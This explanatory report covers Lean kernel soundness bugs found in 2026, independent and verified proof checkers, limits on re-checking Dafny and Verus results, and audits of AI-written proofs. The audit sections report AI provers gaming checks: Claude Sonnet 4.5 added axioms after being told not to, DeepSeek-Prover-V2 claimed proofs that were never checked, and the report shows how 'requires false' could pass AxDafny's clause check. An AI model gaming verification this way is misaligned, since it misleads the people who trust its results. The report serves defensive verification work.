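Five weeks later, Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more ways to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference notes that each needs a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

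The first bug came from the kernel's cache of earlier comparisons. As the arena's corner cases showed, the kernel can accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. To save time, it stored successful comparisons by grouping equal expressions, so once it had accepted a = b and b = c, it would also accept a = c. Its answer therefore depended on what it had compared before. Other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same answer each time, so this was a problem even though a and c are equal in Lean's theory. A crafted input could make the kernel build a recursor whose type did not match its computation rule, and derive `False` from the mismatch.

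An OpenAI agent produced two exploits for this bug. Nanoda and a newer tool called lean-inductive-models rejected both. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

Another bug was in the check for whether a term is a proposition. When the kernel could not work out the answer, it treated the term as not a proposition instead of rejecting it. It then skipped a rule against taking data out of a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, even if one contains the number 1 and the other the number 2. Without the rule, someone could take the numbers out and show that 1 equals 2. Nanoda also accepted the false proof, but Lean's developers believed that Lean4Lean did not have the bug.

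The remaining bug was in Lean's runtime, not in the kernel's rules. Lean counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when none remain. The counter has 32 bits, and a program could create enough references to make it wrap around. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to make the official kernel read memory it had already released, and so prove `False`. Kernels that don't run on Lean's runtime were unaffected.

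The table shows how the three best-known kernels did on these bugs and the one in the Collatz proof:

| Fault | Official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter | Fooled | Did not have this fault | Fooled |
| Comparisons that depended on their order | Fooled | Rejected the exploits | Not stated |
| Faulty test for propositions | Fooled | Fooled | Believed unaffected |
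| Reference counter that wrapped around | Fooled | Unaffected | Probably exposed |

The last entry is an inference from the fact that Lean4Lean is a compiled Lean program and so uses Lean's runtime.

The proposition bug is more worrying than the Collatz proof for people who run two kernels. The Collatz proof needed a separate fault in each kernel, but the proposition bug was the same ordinary mistake in both the official kernel and nanoda, the pair that comparator can use. The release notes don't give a reason for the overlap. Bailey may have followed the official kernel on an unclear point, or made the same natural assumption himself. Lean4Lean apparently got the proposition test right, even though it is a translation of the official kernel. Kernels with a shared history are more likely to share mistakes, but that history can't be used to predict which kernel will catch the next one.

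None of the four faults is known to have made all three kernels accept an invalid proof. This is only weak evidence that the kernels share no faults, since Selsam and others mostly tried to break the official kernel. An attacker targeting all three could look for faults they share.

### More kernels

Lean's developers had advertised its simple foundations and external checkers from early on, partly in response to the periodic soundness bugs in Coq. In the postmortem on the Collatz case, de Moura argued that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof depended on two distinct bugs in two implementations. He added that users need current versions of both. The non-profit behind Lean promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent checkers.

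The Collatz case mostly supports him. A user who ran both the official kernel and a current nanoda would have rejected the proof, even before Lean's own developers knew about the bug. Replaying the proof with the official kernel alone would not have caught it. The proposition bug is evidence against him, since the proof would have passed even with both kernels up to date.

De Moura has also claimed that nanoda caught an arithmetic bug in the official kernel in 2022. The dates don't fit, because nanoda's Lean 4 version was announced in January 2024. An earlier nanoda checked Lean 3 proofs, but it is an unlikely source because the kernel's fast arithmetic on big numbers arrived with Lean 4. Someone may have tested an unreleased version, or run nanoda on the old bug later, or de Moura may have misremembered the year or the tool. The claim should not count as evidence until someone produces a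 record of the catch. The case for independent kernels doesn't depend on this claim, because nanoda has rejected both exploits of the comparison bug.

Extra kernels help only if the user receives unaltered copies. One commenter in a Hacker News discussion of Paulson's post expected models to start attacking the distribution of proof checkers, and thought such attempts would be much more common than soundness bugs. Because the newest versions of Lean include nanoda, updating Lean updates both kernels, which solves the problem of outdated versions that the Collatz case exposed. But a tampered download could replace both kernels at once, and the calculation that assumes independent errors would no longer apply. Someone judging a valuable proof could guard against this by building nanoda from its source code on another computer.

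### Smaller kernels

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson objects to building so much into the kernel. Isabelle and HOL Light define data types and recursive functions with tools outside the kernel, which build each new type from simpler ones and prove its properties using the kernel's basic rules. According to the Hacker News discussion, HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines in a single file, and the only evaluation it performs is substituting an argument into a function. Lean's kernel takes up a directory of C++ files and has nested types, recursion and large-number arithmetic built in.

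Paulson's approach passes the Collatz test because the faulty code, which rewrites nested types, would be untrusted code outside the kernel in Isabelle. If that code lost an argument, it could not create a false theorem. The kernel would reject a later step, or the user would get a true theorem that was less useful than intended.

He blames Lean's stored proofs for the size of its kernel. In a passage from the post quoted by a Hacker News commenter, he says that only systems that keep proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel. This is probably because a kernel that could check only tiny steps would require a proof to record every step of a calculation, which could make the stored proof enormous. If the kernel can calculate for itself, the proof can leave those steps out.

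In *Why not just use Lean?* (April 2026), Paulson argued that stored proofs are pointless in Lean because its logic treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. He prefers Milner's design, which stores no proofs.

The events of July weaken this part of his argument, because without a stored proof, nanoda would have had nothing to check. Milner's design also relies on the programming language to ensure that only the kernel can create theorems. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that even Rust, which people choose for its safety, has a gap in its type system that allows arbitrary memory access. An Isabelle-style kernel assumes that its theorems are genuine, much as Lean's kernel did with Hanson's malformed number. If a metaprogram breaks that assumption, there is no export file for an independent checker to read.

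Paulson accepts that a small kernel can have bugs. In his post on the Collatz case, he acknowledged that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and that another could turn up at any time. His view of attackers has held up less well. In 2022, he discussed a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. He thought that designing proof assistants against such a threat "smacks of paranoia". The Collatz proof shows that the Lean developers' caution about unreviewed AI proofs is sensible even when nobody intends to deceive.

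Lean could move some of its code out of the kernel and still keep its proofs. In July 2024, a participant on Lean's Zulip forum proposed doing this with the code for nested types, the part that later failed. Lean would turn a nested type like `Tree` into several simple types outside the kernel. The kernel would check those, then check a replacement that made the result look like the type the user had written. This scheme would probably have caught an ill-typed label, since the kernel would have to check the user's version against real definitions. But the replacement step would be new trusted code, and the proposal lists conditions that this step would have to enforce to avoid circular definitions.

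Lean 4.34.0 took a smaller step in the same direction. The kernel still generates the recursor for each data type, but it now type-checks the result and confirms that each computation rule returns a value of the right type. The simpler type-checking code can therefore catch mistakes in the complicated code that generates recursors. The developers describe this as an extra layer of defence, because it rejects only declarations that were already malformed.

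### Verified kernels

Another way to avoid mistakes in a kernel is to prove the kernel correct. Candle is a version of HOL Light with a proof that it accepts only theorems that follow in HOL Light's logic. The proof covers the machine code as well as the source code. MetaRocq includes a type checker for a large part of Rocq's logic, with a proof in Rocq that the checker follows a written specification of the rules. According to a comment on Hacker News, Isabelle also has a verified proof checker, but Isabelle does not normally store the proofs that the checker would need.

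Proving that a kernel follows Lean's rules would rule out mistakes like the Collatz bug. The rules require every argument to have the right type, and the kernel skipped the check for one, so an attempted proof would have failed there. The same is true of the proposition test, as long as the specification states the rule correctly.

Verifying the source code alone would not have caught the reference-counting bug, because it was in the runtime. Compilers can also introduce errors. In the same Hacker News thread as the comment about Isabelle, a commenter who had written a SAT solver recalled a bug in gcc, a widely used C compiler, that made another solver, MiniSat, report that a solvable problem had no solution. Candle avoids this because its proof covers the machine code, but most verified checkers depend on an ordinary compiler at some point.

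Candle covers HOL Light's logic and MetaRocq covers Rocq's, so neither can check a Lean proof. Candle had the easier task because HOL Light's logic is so small. MetaRocq handles a logic closer to Lean's, but its checker leaves out some of Rocq's features. Whether it would have rejected Stérin's seven false proofs depends on whether they used the features it covers.

For Lean, the closest equivalent is Lean4Lean, whose proof of correctness is unfinished. The part finished by July 2026 evidently did not rule out the missing check on phantom parameters. Once the proof covers data types, Lean4Lean should catch mistakes of this kind, even ones that the official kernel and nanoda share. Until then, it is likely to miss some of the official kernel's mistakes when used as a third kernel.

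## Can a Dafny or Verus result be re-checked independently?

Only parts of a Dafny or Verus result can be re-checked independently. Neither tool normally keeps a proof, so there is no equivalent of Lean's export file to give to another checker. You can run the verifier again, but that repeats the solver's search with the same software, and renaming a variable or updating the solver sometimes makes the search time out. Researchers have built independent checks for individual steps, but none covers the whole process for either tool.

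### From a program to a formula

Dafny translates a program into Boogie, a small language designed for verification. The Boogie tool turns each procedure into a formula called a verification condition, and the procedure is correct if the formula is always true. Z3 then tries to decide whether it is. Verus uses its own intermediate language, AIR. RustRepo's *Verified Rust for low-level systems code*, a copy of an early Verus README, describes AIR as a language of `assert` and `assume` statements that Verus translates into queries for Z3.

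Suppose x starts at 1 or more, and the author of this program claims that it ends at 4 or more:

```
x := x + 1;
x := x + x;
```

The textbook method starts from the claim and works backwards. Before the second line runs, x + x must be at least 4. Before the first line runs, (x + 1) + (x + 1) must be at least 4. The verification condition is therefore that x ≥ 1 implies (x + 1) + (x + 1) ≥ 4.

Working backwards like this copies expressions, and thirty lines like the second would produce over a billion copies of x. Boogie avoids the problem by giving each successive value of x its own name and turning the assignments into assumptions:

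```
assume x1 >= 1;
assume x2 == x1 + 1;
assume x3 == x2 + x2;
assert x3 >= 4;
```

The verification condition is now that the three assumptions imply the last line. To test it, Z3 searches for numbers that satisfy all three assumptions and also x3 < 4. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", no such numbers exist and the program is verified.

A small bug in the translation could make Z3's answer meaningless. If Boogie failed to give the updated variable a new name, the first line of the program would become `assume x == x + 1`. No number satisfies that, so Z3 would never find a counterexample, and any later claim would pass.

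The translators are large enough for such bugs to be a concern. Boogie has over 30,000 lines of C#, and Dafny's translation into Boogie adds about 17,000. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan note in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler.

### Running a second solver

Every "verified" result depends on the solver answering "unsatisfiable", and that answer normally comes with nothing to check. If the solver finds a counterexample instead, it can give the values, and anyone can check them by putting them into the formula.

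TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a wrong answer of this kind from cvc5, another widely used SMT solver. The query asked whether 2a + b = 4 has a solution in a finite field, a number system that wraps around at a very large prime. It does (a = 0 and b = 4), but one of cvc5's specialised solvers returned "unsatisfiable". The solver had assumed that a and b were each 0 or 1, which would make 2a + b at most 3, but nothing in the query restricted them to those values. On 27 February 2026, cvc5's developers merged a fix that moved six lines of code. The bug affected verifiers for zero-knowledge programs, which can prove facts about data without revealing it. It probably did not affect Dafny and Verus, which normally use Z3.

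A second solver would probably have found a solution and exposed the mistake. Dafny and Verus can both save their queries in a standard format, so trying another solver is fairly easy and worth doing for important results.

Running a second solver is still weaker than checking a proof. Both solvers receive the same formula, so they would both accept the program with `assume x == x + 1`. The second solver may also time out, which doesn't show whether the first was right. If both return "unsatisfiable", you have to trust that two large programs did not make the same mistake, because there are no proof steps for a small checker to verify.

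### Certificates for the solver's answer

An SMT solver can also write a certificate for its answer, as SAT solvers do for `bv_decide`. In the example, the negated condition consists of four claims that cannot all be true. A certificate for it needs little more than a multiplier for each claim:

| Claim | With everything on one side | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 1 | x1 − 1 ≥ 0 | 2 | 2·x1 − 2 ≥ 0 |
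| x2 = x1 + 1 | x2 − x1 − 1 = 0 | 2 | 2·x2 − 2·x1 − 2 = 0 |
| x3 = x2 + x2 | x3 − 2·x2 = 0 | 1 | x3 − 2·x2 = 0 |
| x3 < 4 | 4 − x3 > 0 | 1 | 4 − x3 > 0 |

When the checker adds up the last column, the variables and constants cancel, leaving 0 > 0. The solver had to find the multipliers, but the checker only multiplies and adds. A certificate for the cvc5 bug would have had to cite the facts that a and b were bits. The query contained no such facts, so a careful checker would have rejected the certificate.

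Most queries also contain many claims joined by "and" and "or", so the certificate needs logical steps as well as arithmetic. LRAT, the standard format for SAT solvers' certificates, can record the logical steps. Suppose the four claims are numbered 1 to 4, and clause 5 records the result of the arithmetic, that at least one of them is false. The LRAT proof is then one line:

```
6 0 1 2 3 4 5 0
```

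The 6 is the number of the new clause. The clause's alternatives would come next, but a 0 follows immediately, so there are none. A clause with no alternatives can never be true, so deriving it proves a contradiction. The remaining numbers list the clauses to use, so the checker never has to search, which keeps it simple. The final 0 ends the line. Clauses 1 to 4 make all four claims true, and clause 5 requires one of them to be false.

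LRAT checking cannot confirm that the arithmetic behind clause 5 is correct, because an LRAT file represents each claim only as a numbered variable that can be true or false. LRAT is enough by itself only when the whole problem can be reduced to such variables.

SMT certificates cover the arithmetic too. cvc5 can write proofs in several formats, including Alethe, which Carcara, a separate program written in Rust, can check. A proof assistant can also rebuild a solver's proof so that its own kernel checks every step. Lean has a tool that does this for cvc5. Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers (2021), in *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator*, cite similar work by Böhme and Weber on Z3's proofs and by Fleury and Schurr on veriT's proofs in Isabelle, as well as SMTCoq, which connects solvers to Coq.

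A certificate for a Dafny query would be more complicated than the one above, because Dafny also sends the solver general axioms, such as axioms about sets. The certificate must record which values the solver substituted into each axiom. The checker can repeat the substitutions, but it takes the axioms as given. If two axioms contradicted each other, the solver could produce a certificate for any claim, and the checker would accept it.

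Switching to a solver with better certificates may also take work. Programmers often add annotations until Z3 succeeds, and cvc5 may need different ones.

### Certificates for the translation

Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers changed Boogie so that each successful run also produces a proof for Isabelle. The proof shows that if the verification condition is true, the Boogie program is correct. They chose this over proving Boogie correct because Boogie's code is large and changes often. A proof about one run only has to connect that run's input with its output.

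In the example, the proof must show that the assumptions allow every run of the original program. If x starts at 5, it becomes 6 and then 12, so x1 = 5, x2 = 6 and x3 = 12 must satisfy the assumptions. The translated version may allow extra runs, which at worst cause a false alarm, but if it leaves out a real run, the solver may miss an error. The faulty `assume x == x + 1` would leave out every run, so the proof would fail.

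The developers tested this on 100 programs from Boogie's own test suite and produced certificates for 96. They chose programs that used only features their tool supported, or that they could easily rewrite to fit, so 96% overstates how often it would work on arbitrary Boogie programs. For ten small algorithms of 22 to 76 lines, Isabelle took 19 to 53 seconds to check each certificate, and the certificates were 41 to 89 times as long as the programs. Checking usually took less than a second per line. If that rate held for larger programs, 10,000 lines of Boogie would take up to about three hours, which is practical for a release but not for every edit.

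The certificate leaves some of Boogie's work unchecked, including an early stage that replaces procedure calls with their contracts. It also assumes that the verification condition is true, so a complete check would still need a certificate from the solver.

In *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (2024), Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues applied the same approach to the step before Boogie. They worked with Viper, a verification language that tools for Go, Java and Rust translate programs into. They added fewer than 500 lines to Viper's translator, mostly to record hints about which of several translations it had used. Isabelle then checked the translation of all 72 test files, taking 39 seconds on average and about four minutes at most. The files averaged 54 lines, and the researchers had adapted many of them to fit the supported part of Viper, which excluded loops.

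These certificates do not yet cover Dafny because Dafny represents the computer's memory with Boogie's maps, which work like dictionaries, and the 2021 certificates do not support maps. For Viper, Parthasarathy and colleagues replaced the maps with ordinary functions and a few axioms, then proved that the axioms in that part of the translation do not contradict each other. They say the same method could work for Dafny, but they did not try it.

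A user of these certificates has to trust Isabelle's kernel and the researchers' definitions of what Boogie and Viper programs mean. Since Isabelle does not normally store proofs, re-checking a certificate means running Isabelle again.

### Connecting Dafny and Rust to proof assistants

Nezamabadi and colleagues used the proof assistant HOL4 to define the meaning of programs in a subset of Dafny with recursive methods, loops and arrays. They wrote two new tools for this subset and proved both correct against that definition. One generates verification conditions, and the other compiles programs to CakeML, a language that already had a compiler verified down to machine code.

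The test case for the whole process was a recursive function that returns 91 for every input n up to 100 and n − 10 for larger inputs. The final theorem is about the compiled CakeML function, so you do not have to trust Dafny's verifier, its usual compiler or Z3. However, an unverified program reads the Dafny source and passes it to HOL4. If that program misread the source, the theorem would describe different code.

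The main limitation is the manual work. The tools do not yet connect to an SMT solver, so the researchers proved the verification conditions by hand for the 91 function and for a method that swaps two array elements. They did not attempt linear search or a simple sum because manual proof does not scale. They plan to add a solver.

The new tools also differ slightly from Dafny in how they treat new arrays. In Dafny, a new array can contain any values until the program fills it, but the HOL4 version gives every element a default value. The new tools could therefore verify a program that relies on new arrays containing zeros, while Dafny would reject it. This is safe with the new compiler, which also fills arrays with the default, but the result might not hold if the program is compiled with Dafny's usual compiler.

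For Rust, another option is to skip Verus and prove the program correct in Lean. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes doing this with cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation. Aeneas and Hax translate the Rust code into Lean, and AI provers write the proofs. The paper claims that AI output cannot compromise soundness because Lean's kernel checks every proof. That is too strong given the kernel bugs found in July, but other kernels can re-check a Lean proof, which is not possible with a Verus result. This approach still depends on a correct translation from Rust to Lean, since a mistake there could produce a correct proof about the wrong program.

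Running a program and its translation and comparing the results can reveal translation mistakes. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) describes a tool that does this for Python programs, which it translates into Dafny or Lean. These tests cover only the inputs tried, but they do not depend on the solver or the proof.

The VeriPy developers also found that a Lean proof file could add `False` as a hypothesis. The theorem would then say that the program is correct if `False` is true, and this can be proved trivially without axioms. Even after a proof is moved to Lean, the theorem therefore still has to be compared with a trusted statement.

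There is less work of this kind on Verus. wal.sh's *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, a set of notes on a talk about coding agents, mentions VerusBelt, a 2026 project on the theory behind Verus's additions to Rust's type system. A proof about the theory can show that the rules are sound, but not that the Verus verifier applies them correctly. In April 2026, the publication list on the Verus site had no paper about certificates for solver answers or exporting proofs to a proof assistant, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, since the list also left out VerusBelt.

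### The steps that remain unchecked

The table shows which independent checks exist for each step as of late 2026:

| Step | Dafny | Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Source code to intermediate language | None for Dafny's own translator | None known |
| Intermediate language to formula | Isabelle certificates for a subset of Boogie without maps | None known |
| Solver's answer | Certificates are possible, but Dafny does not normally request them | Certificates are possible, but Verus does not normally request them |
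| Source code to running program | Verified compiler for a small subset | None for the ordinary Rust compiler |

Certificates for the solver's answer are the most developed of these checks, but the translation may be the bigger risk for machine-written programs. A model that makes many attempts could find an unusual combination of language features that the translator mistranslates. A second solver or a solver certificate would not catch the error, because both start from the translated formula.

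For now, someone who receives an important Dafny or Verus program from a model can verify it again from a clean copy, run another solver on the saved queries, and test the compiled program. Of these, only testing can reveal a mistake in the translation or the compiler. If the program is small and the result is valuable, it may be worth proving the most important part again in Lean, where independent kernels can check the proof.

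## What have these checks found in published machine-generated proofs?

Published audits of AI-written proofs have mostly found proofs that relied on compiled code, and some with gaps or extra axioms. The published counts do not include a benchmark proof that exploited a kernel bug. People who read the theorem statements also found valid proofs of theorems that weren't the ones the benchmark's creators meant.

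### Theorems that Lean never checked

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a model that the company DeepSeek trained by trial and error to write Lean proofs. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report that Lean's kernel had never checked at least three of the model's claimed proofs. One was for miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 olympiad-style problems, and two were for PutnamBench, which takes its problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

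One of the three is about an n × n grid in which every entry is 1 or −1 and the rows are orthogonal. The task is to prove that if the entries where a of the rows cross b of the columns are all 1, then ab ≤ n. The model rewrote this inequality in terms of cardinals, which Lean uses for the sizes of possibly infinite sets. It then relied on a single call to `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma, for the entire mathematical argument.

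In Lean 4.9, `apply?` could fill a gap with a hidden `sorry` without logging an error. Lean would normally have warned about the `sorry` when it added the theorem to the environment. In this proof, the conversion to cardinals caused a second error, which stopped the elaborator before it added the theorem. Lean showed neither an error nor a warning, so the proof appeared to succeed. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.

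Because the theorem was missing from the environment, `#print axioms` should have failed with an unknown-theorem error. lean4checker alone might have passed the file, since it replays only the declarations it finds. SafeVerify and comparator look for the theorem by name, so they should reject the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this bug among the problems that comparator does not address, but that seems wrong, because a theorem that Lean never stored can't appear in the export.

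They also take the case as a sign that provers trained by trial and error will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are too few to tell whether the model had learned the trick or found it by chance.

GasStationManager has published versions of SafeVerify for re-checking specific sets of proofs. According to *SafeVerify*, one runs on Lean 4.9 and can check DeepSeek-Prover-V2's miniF2F solutions. Others are for Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions, Seed-Prover's published solutions, and the Trinity system's proof of a result related to the abc conjecture. The README includes no results from any of them, so it is unclear how many solutions in each set would fail.

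### Proofs that compile but fail a stricter check

In December 2025, Patel published counts for general-purpose coding agents. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a sample of 50 problems from each of six sets, including the three difficulty levels of *FATE* (2025), an algebra benchmark. He then ran SafeVerify on every solution that compiled without `sorry`:

| Problem set | Problems | Compiled without `sorry` | Passed SafeVerify |
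|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-M | 50 | 48 | 46 |
| FATE-H | 50 | 19 | 15 |
| FATE-X | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| FormalIMO | 50 | 14 | 12 |
| miniF2F | 50 | 45 | 34 |
| PutnamBench | 50 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 300 | 139 | 118 |

SafeVerify rejected 21 of the 139 solutions, or 15%. In Patel's totals by model, which include more solutions, it rejected 31 of 234 from Opus 4.5, 6 of 45 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 2 of 92 from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex.

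Most of the rejected proofs used `native_decide`. Some used it for trivial computations, such as showing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. Others used it to solve the whole problem. For example, a 1990 Putnam problem asks how many pairs of subsets of the numbers 1 to 10 satisfy a certain condition, and the model's entire proof was to have compiled code go through about a million pairs and count them. The answer, 17,711, is correct, but a contestant could not solve the problem that way.

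These rejections therefore show how many proofs broke the usual rules, and most of the rejected theorems are probably true. The more serious cases came from Sonnet 4.5, which occasionally added its own axioms after Patel told it not to. An axiom audit alone would have caught both kinds of violation. SafeVerify can also reject good proofs because identical text in two files can produce different stored terms, as Wieser pointed out in the same discussion.

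A faulty search for `sorry` can change results too. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of how provers use error messages, initially classified 3,197 recorded results as successes. Its screening program had missed some of Lean's warnings about `sorry`, which put the word in backquotes. After the researchers corrected this and re-verified the results, 224 (7%) became failures. They had also fixed a mismatch in the file headers, so the missed warnings may not explain all 224. `#print axioms` would have avoided the problem with the warnings because it reports `sorryAx` however Lean words them.

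### What AI labs and benchmark authors run

In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Rute (2025) asked several groups whether they used Comparator on their results. Thomas Zhu replied that the team behind Seed-Prover, ByteDance's prover, had used neither Comparator nor SafeVerify. For benchmark results, the team accepted a proof if Lean gave no errors or `sorry` warnings and the proof used only the three standard axioms. For its final submissions, the team also checked that Lean treated the proved statement and the original as equal by computation. This check wrongly rejected a few proofs, which the team then inspected by hand.

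Zhu called the first step a crude check, but it can catch problems that a search for errors would miss. Seed-Prover's published solutions use Lean 4.14, which still had the `apply?` bug, and asking for the axioms of a missing theorem would have exposed the bug. The procedure, as Zhu described it, did not include a replay, so a theorem that the kernel had not checked could have passed.

Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to prove results from the list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, checked his proofs by hand or with a script that he said was easily exploitable. Comparator's warning against building a submission beforehand put him off, because he often worked on a file for a long time before finishing it. In December 2025, Rute advised him to write a challenge file afterwards and run comparator anyway. Rute thought the attack behind the warning was beyond the AI available then, but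 that assumption is less safe now that models have helped find kernel bugs the following summer.

Rute also asked George Tsoukalas whether PutnamBench used comparator to check submissions, but Tsoukalas did not reply in that discussion. According to the *SafeVerify* README, the benchmark's official leaderboard has used SafeVerify for some submissions. The README doesn't specify which ones or whether any failed.

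Other benchmarks search the source text. *FATE*'s checker removes comments and rejects any solution containing keywords such as `axiom`, `opaque` or `unsafe`. It then requires the problem's definitions and lemmas to appear exactly as in the original and in the same order. Lean compiles the remaining solutions to check that they have no errors or `sorry`.

Hatfield (2026) combined a text search with an axiom audit in *zero-trust AI benchmark*. His benchmark used 297 formalised conjectures that Google DeepMind had collected as unsolved. He compiled each proof with warnings treated as errors, rejected any that contained one of 19 banned words such as `sorry` and `native_decide`, and ran `#print axioms`. One proof passed. It was Gemini 3 Flash's solution to the 24th problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green, and it took the model 178 seconds.

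Johan Commelin, a Mathlib maintainer, recommended comparator instead. Adomas Baliuka, another Lean user, objected to the name "zero-trust" because Lean code can appear to prove a theorem in ways that these checks would not catch. Hatfield agreed that his checks did not cover redefined terms or changes to the statement and planned to add comparator.

The one success had a different explanation. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the theorem was a trivial upper bound already in the literature, and that the collection had wrongly labelled it as open. Comparator would presumably have accepted the proof too, because it was a valid proof of the statement in the file. Hatfield withdrew the claim after a person read the statement.

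*Lean Eval* is stricter than either of these benchmarks because it requires both comparator and nanoda. The service archives each submission before judging it. It publishes accepted source code two months later if the submitter has agreed to a scheduled release, so others can re-check those proofs with newer kernels. Submitters with private repositories can keep their code private, and outsiders must then trust the recorded result. The project's documentation does not include the number of rejected submissions.

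### The Equational Theories project

Some projects have too many results for anyone to look through. The Equational Theories project had explicitly proved 10,657 implications true in Lean and 586,925 false. In *Checks for correctness*, Rute (2025) asked the project whether the proofs used only standard axioms and whether all of them had been run through lean4checker.

David Renshaw answered the first question. The project tags its results, and its code runs Lean's `collectAxioms` function on everything with that tag, so this audit would miss an untagged result. Nobody in the discussion confirmed that all the results had reached lean4checker. The tool would not have raised an error for a missing result, because it checks the declarations it finds and has no list of expected ones.

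Andrés Goens pointed out a larger gap. The project proved some implications directly and derived the rest from those. For example, if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but not C, then B can't imply C. An ordinary program did this reasoning, so that program was part of the trusted base. Contributors had discussed a single Lean theorem that would cover the whole result but had not finished it. Shreyas Srinivas recalled that the unfinished version used `native_decide`.

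No one in the discussion found a wrong implication. Neither check would have caught a mistake in the program, though, because neither covered the implications the program had worked out.

### When the statement is wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also audited the benchmark problems. They ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems counting repeats across versions. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings and, for 398 of them, proved there was a fault, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem.

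Half of the 398 were uses of an axiom or `sorry` in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released. A prover could cite such an axiom instead of proving anything. An audit that permits only the three standard axioms would reject any proof that did so.

An audit cannot detect most other faults, because they concern what the theorem says. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark compares two sets, the numbers a² + 1 and the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that the second set contains everything in the first and more. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, but the Lean version uses natural numbers, and Lean rounds negative differences of natural numbers up to 0. As a result, b² − 4b + 5 equals 5 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the Lean version, the number 2 is in the first set (with a = 1) but not in the second, so the statement cannot be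 proved.

A fault can also make a problem far too easy. In an early version of CombiBench, one theorem assumed that an infinite word repeats every N letters and does not repeat with any smaller period. The smaller periods included 0, and every word repeats when shifted by 0 letters, so the assumptions contradicted each other. A prover could derive any conclusion from them without using an axiom. Every kernel would accept that proof, and comparator would report that the statement matched.

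Faults of the first kind lower a prover's score, and faults of the second kind raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's smaller version then solved three of the corrected versions, and Kimina-Prover solved two. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a corrected version of miniF2F that restores many problems that earlier versions had simplified. Every prover tested scored lower on it.

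Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 92 problems with known faults and asked it about each type of fault. It found 91% of them, but about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms, so people still have to judge the results. Sometimes a prover exposes a fault by accident. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 124 with a trivial proof because the Lean version was weaker than the problem Erdős had in mind, which nobody had noticed before.

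### AxDafny

For verified programs, the most detailed published account of such checks is for AxDafny, an agent that writes Dafny code and repairs it using the verifier's error messages. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe a series of checks on each attempt:

1. A program extracts the `requires` and `ensures` clauses from the original file and confirms that they all appear in the new one.
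2. A text filter rejects `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` and `{:extern}`.
3. Dafny verifies the file.
4. A language model looks for cheating that the other steps miss, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true.

As described, the clause check allows extra clauses. A model could add `requires false` to the method it was supposed to write. No input satisfies that clause, so any code would verify, and the original clauses would still be in the file. The benchmark's rules forbid changing the given specification, but the clause check alone would not enforce them.

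The text filter covers four of the eight kinds of finding that `dafny audit` reports. It omits, for instance, lemmas that have an `ensures` clause but no body. Dafny may warn about some of the omitted cases, but running the audit as well would be a simple way to find them without relying on a model's judgement.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, where the code and its specification are given and the agent must supply the missing proof hints. On a new set of 250 competition problems, where it also had to write the code, it verified 141, while GPT-5.5 verified 29 in a single attempt. Breen and colleagues do not report how many attempts each check rejected, so it is unclear how often the agent tried to cheat.

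The researchers did report checking the specifications. A model compared all 250 with the original problems and flagged 14, which the researchers then corrected. In one, the answer was supposed to be a set of chosen objects, but the specification allowed the same object to appear twice. They also tried to verify programs that always return a constant or empty answer. None passed in the 234 cases where this test applied, which is good evidence that the specifications aren't trivial.

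Finally, they compiled the verified programs for the easy and medium problems to Python and ran the competition's own tests:

| Difficulty | Problems | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Used too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

Breen and colleagues observed no wrong answers, although a program that ran out of time might have got a later test wrong. The specifications define the correct answer but don't limit running time. Compiling Dafny to Python also slows programs down, so some of the algorithms that timed out might pass in a faster language.

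### Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. It uses only the three standard axioms. Anthropic names comparator and nanoda as external checkers, but only nanoda is an independent kernel. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, comparator's own contribution was to confirm that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib.

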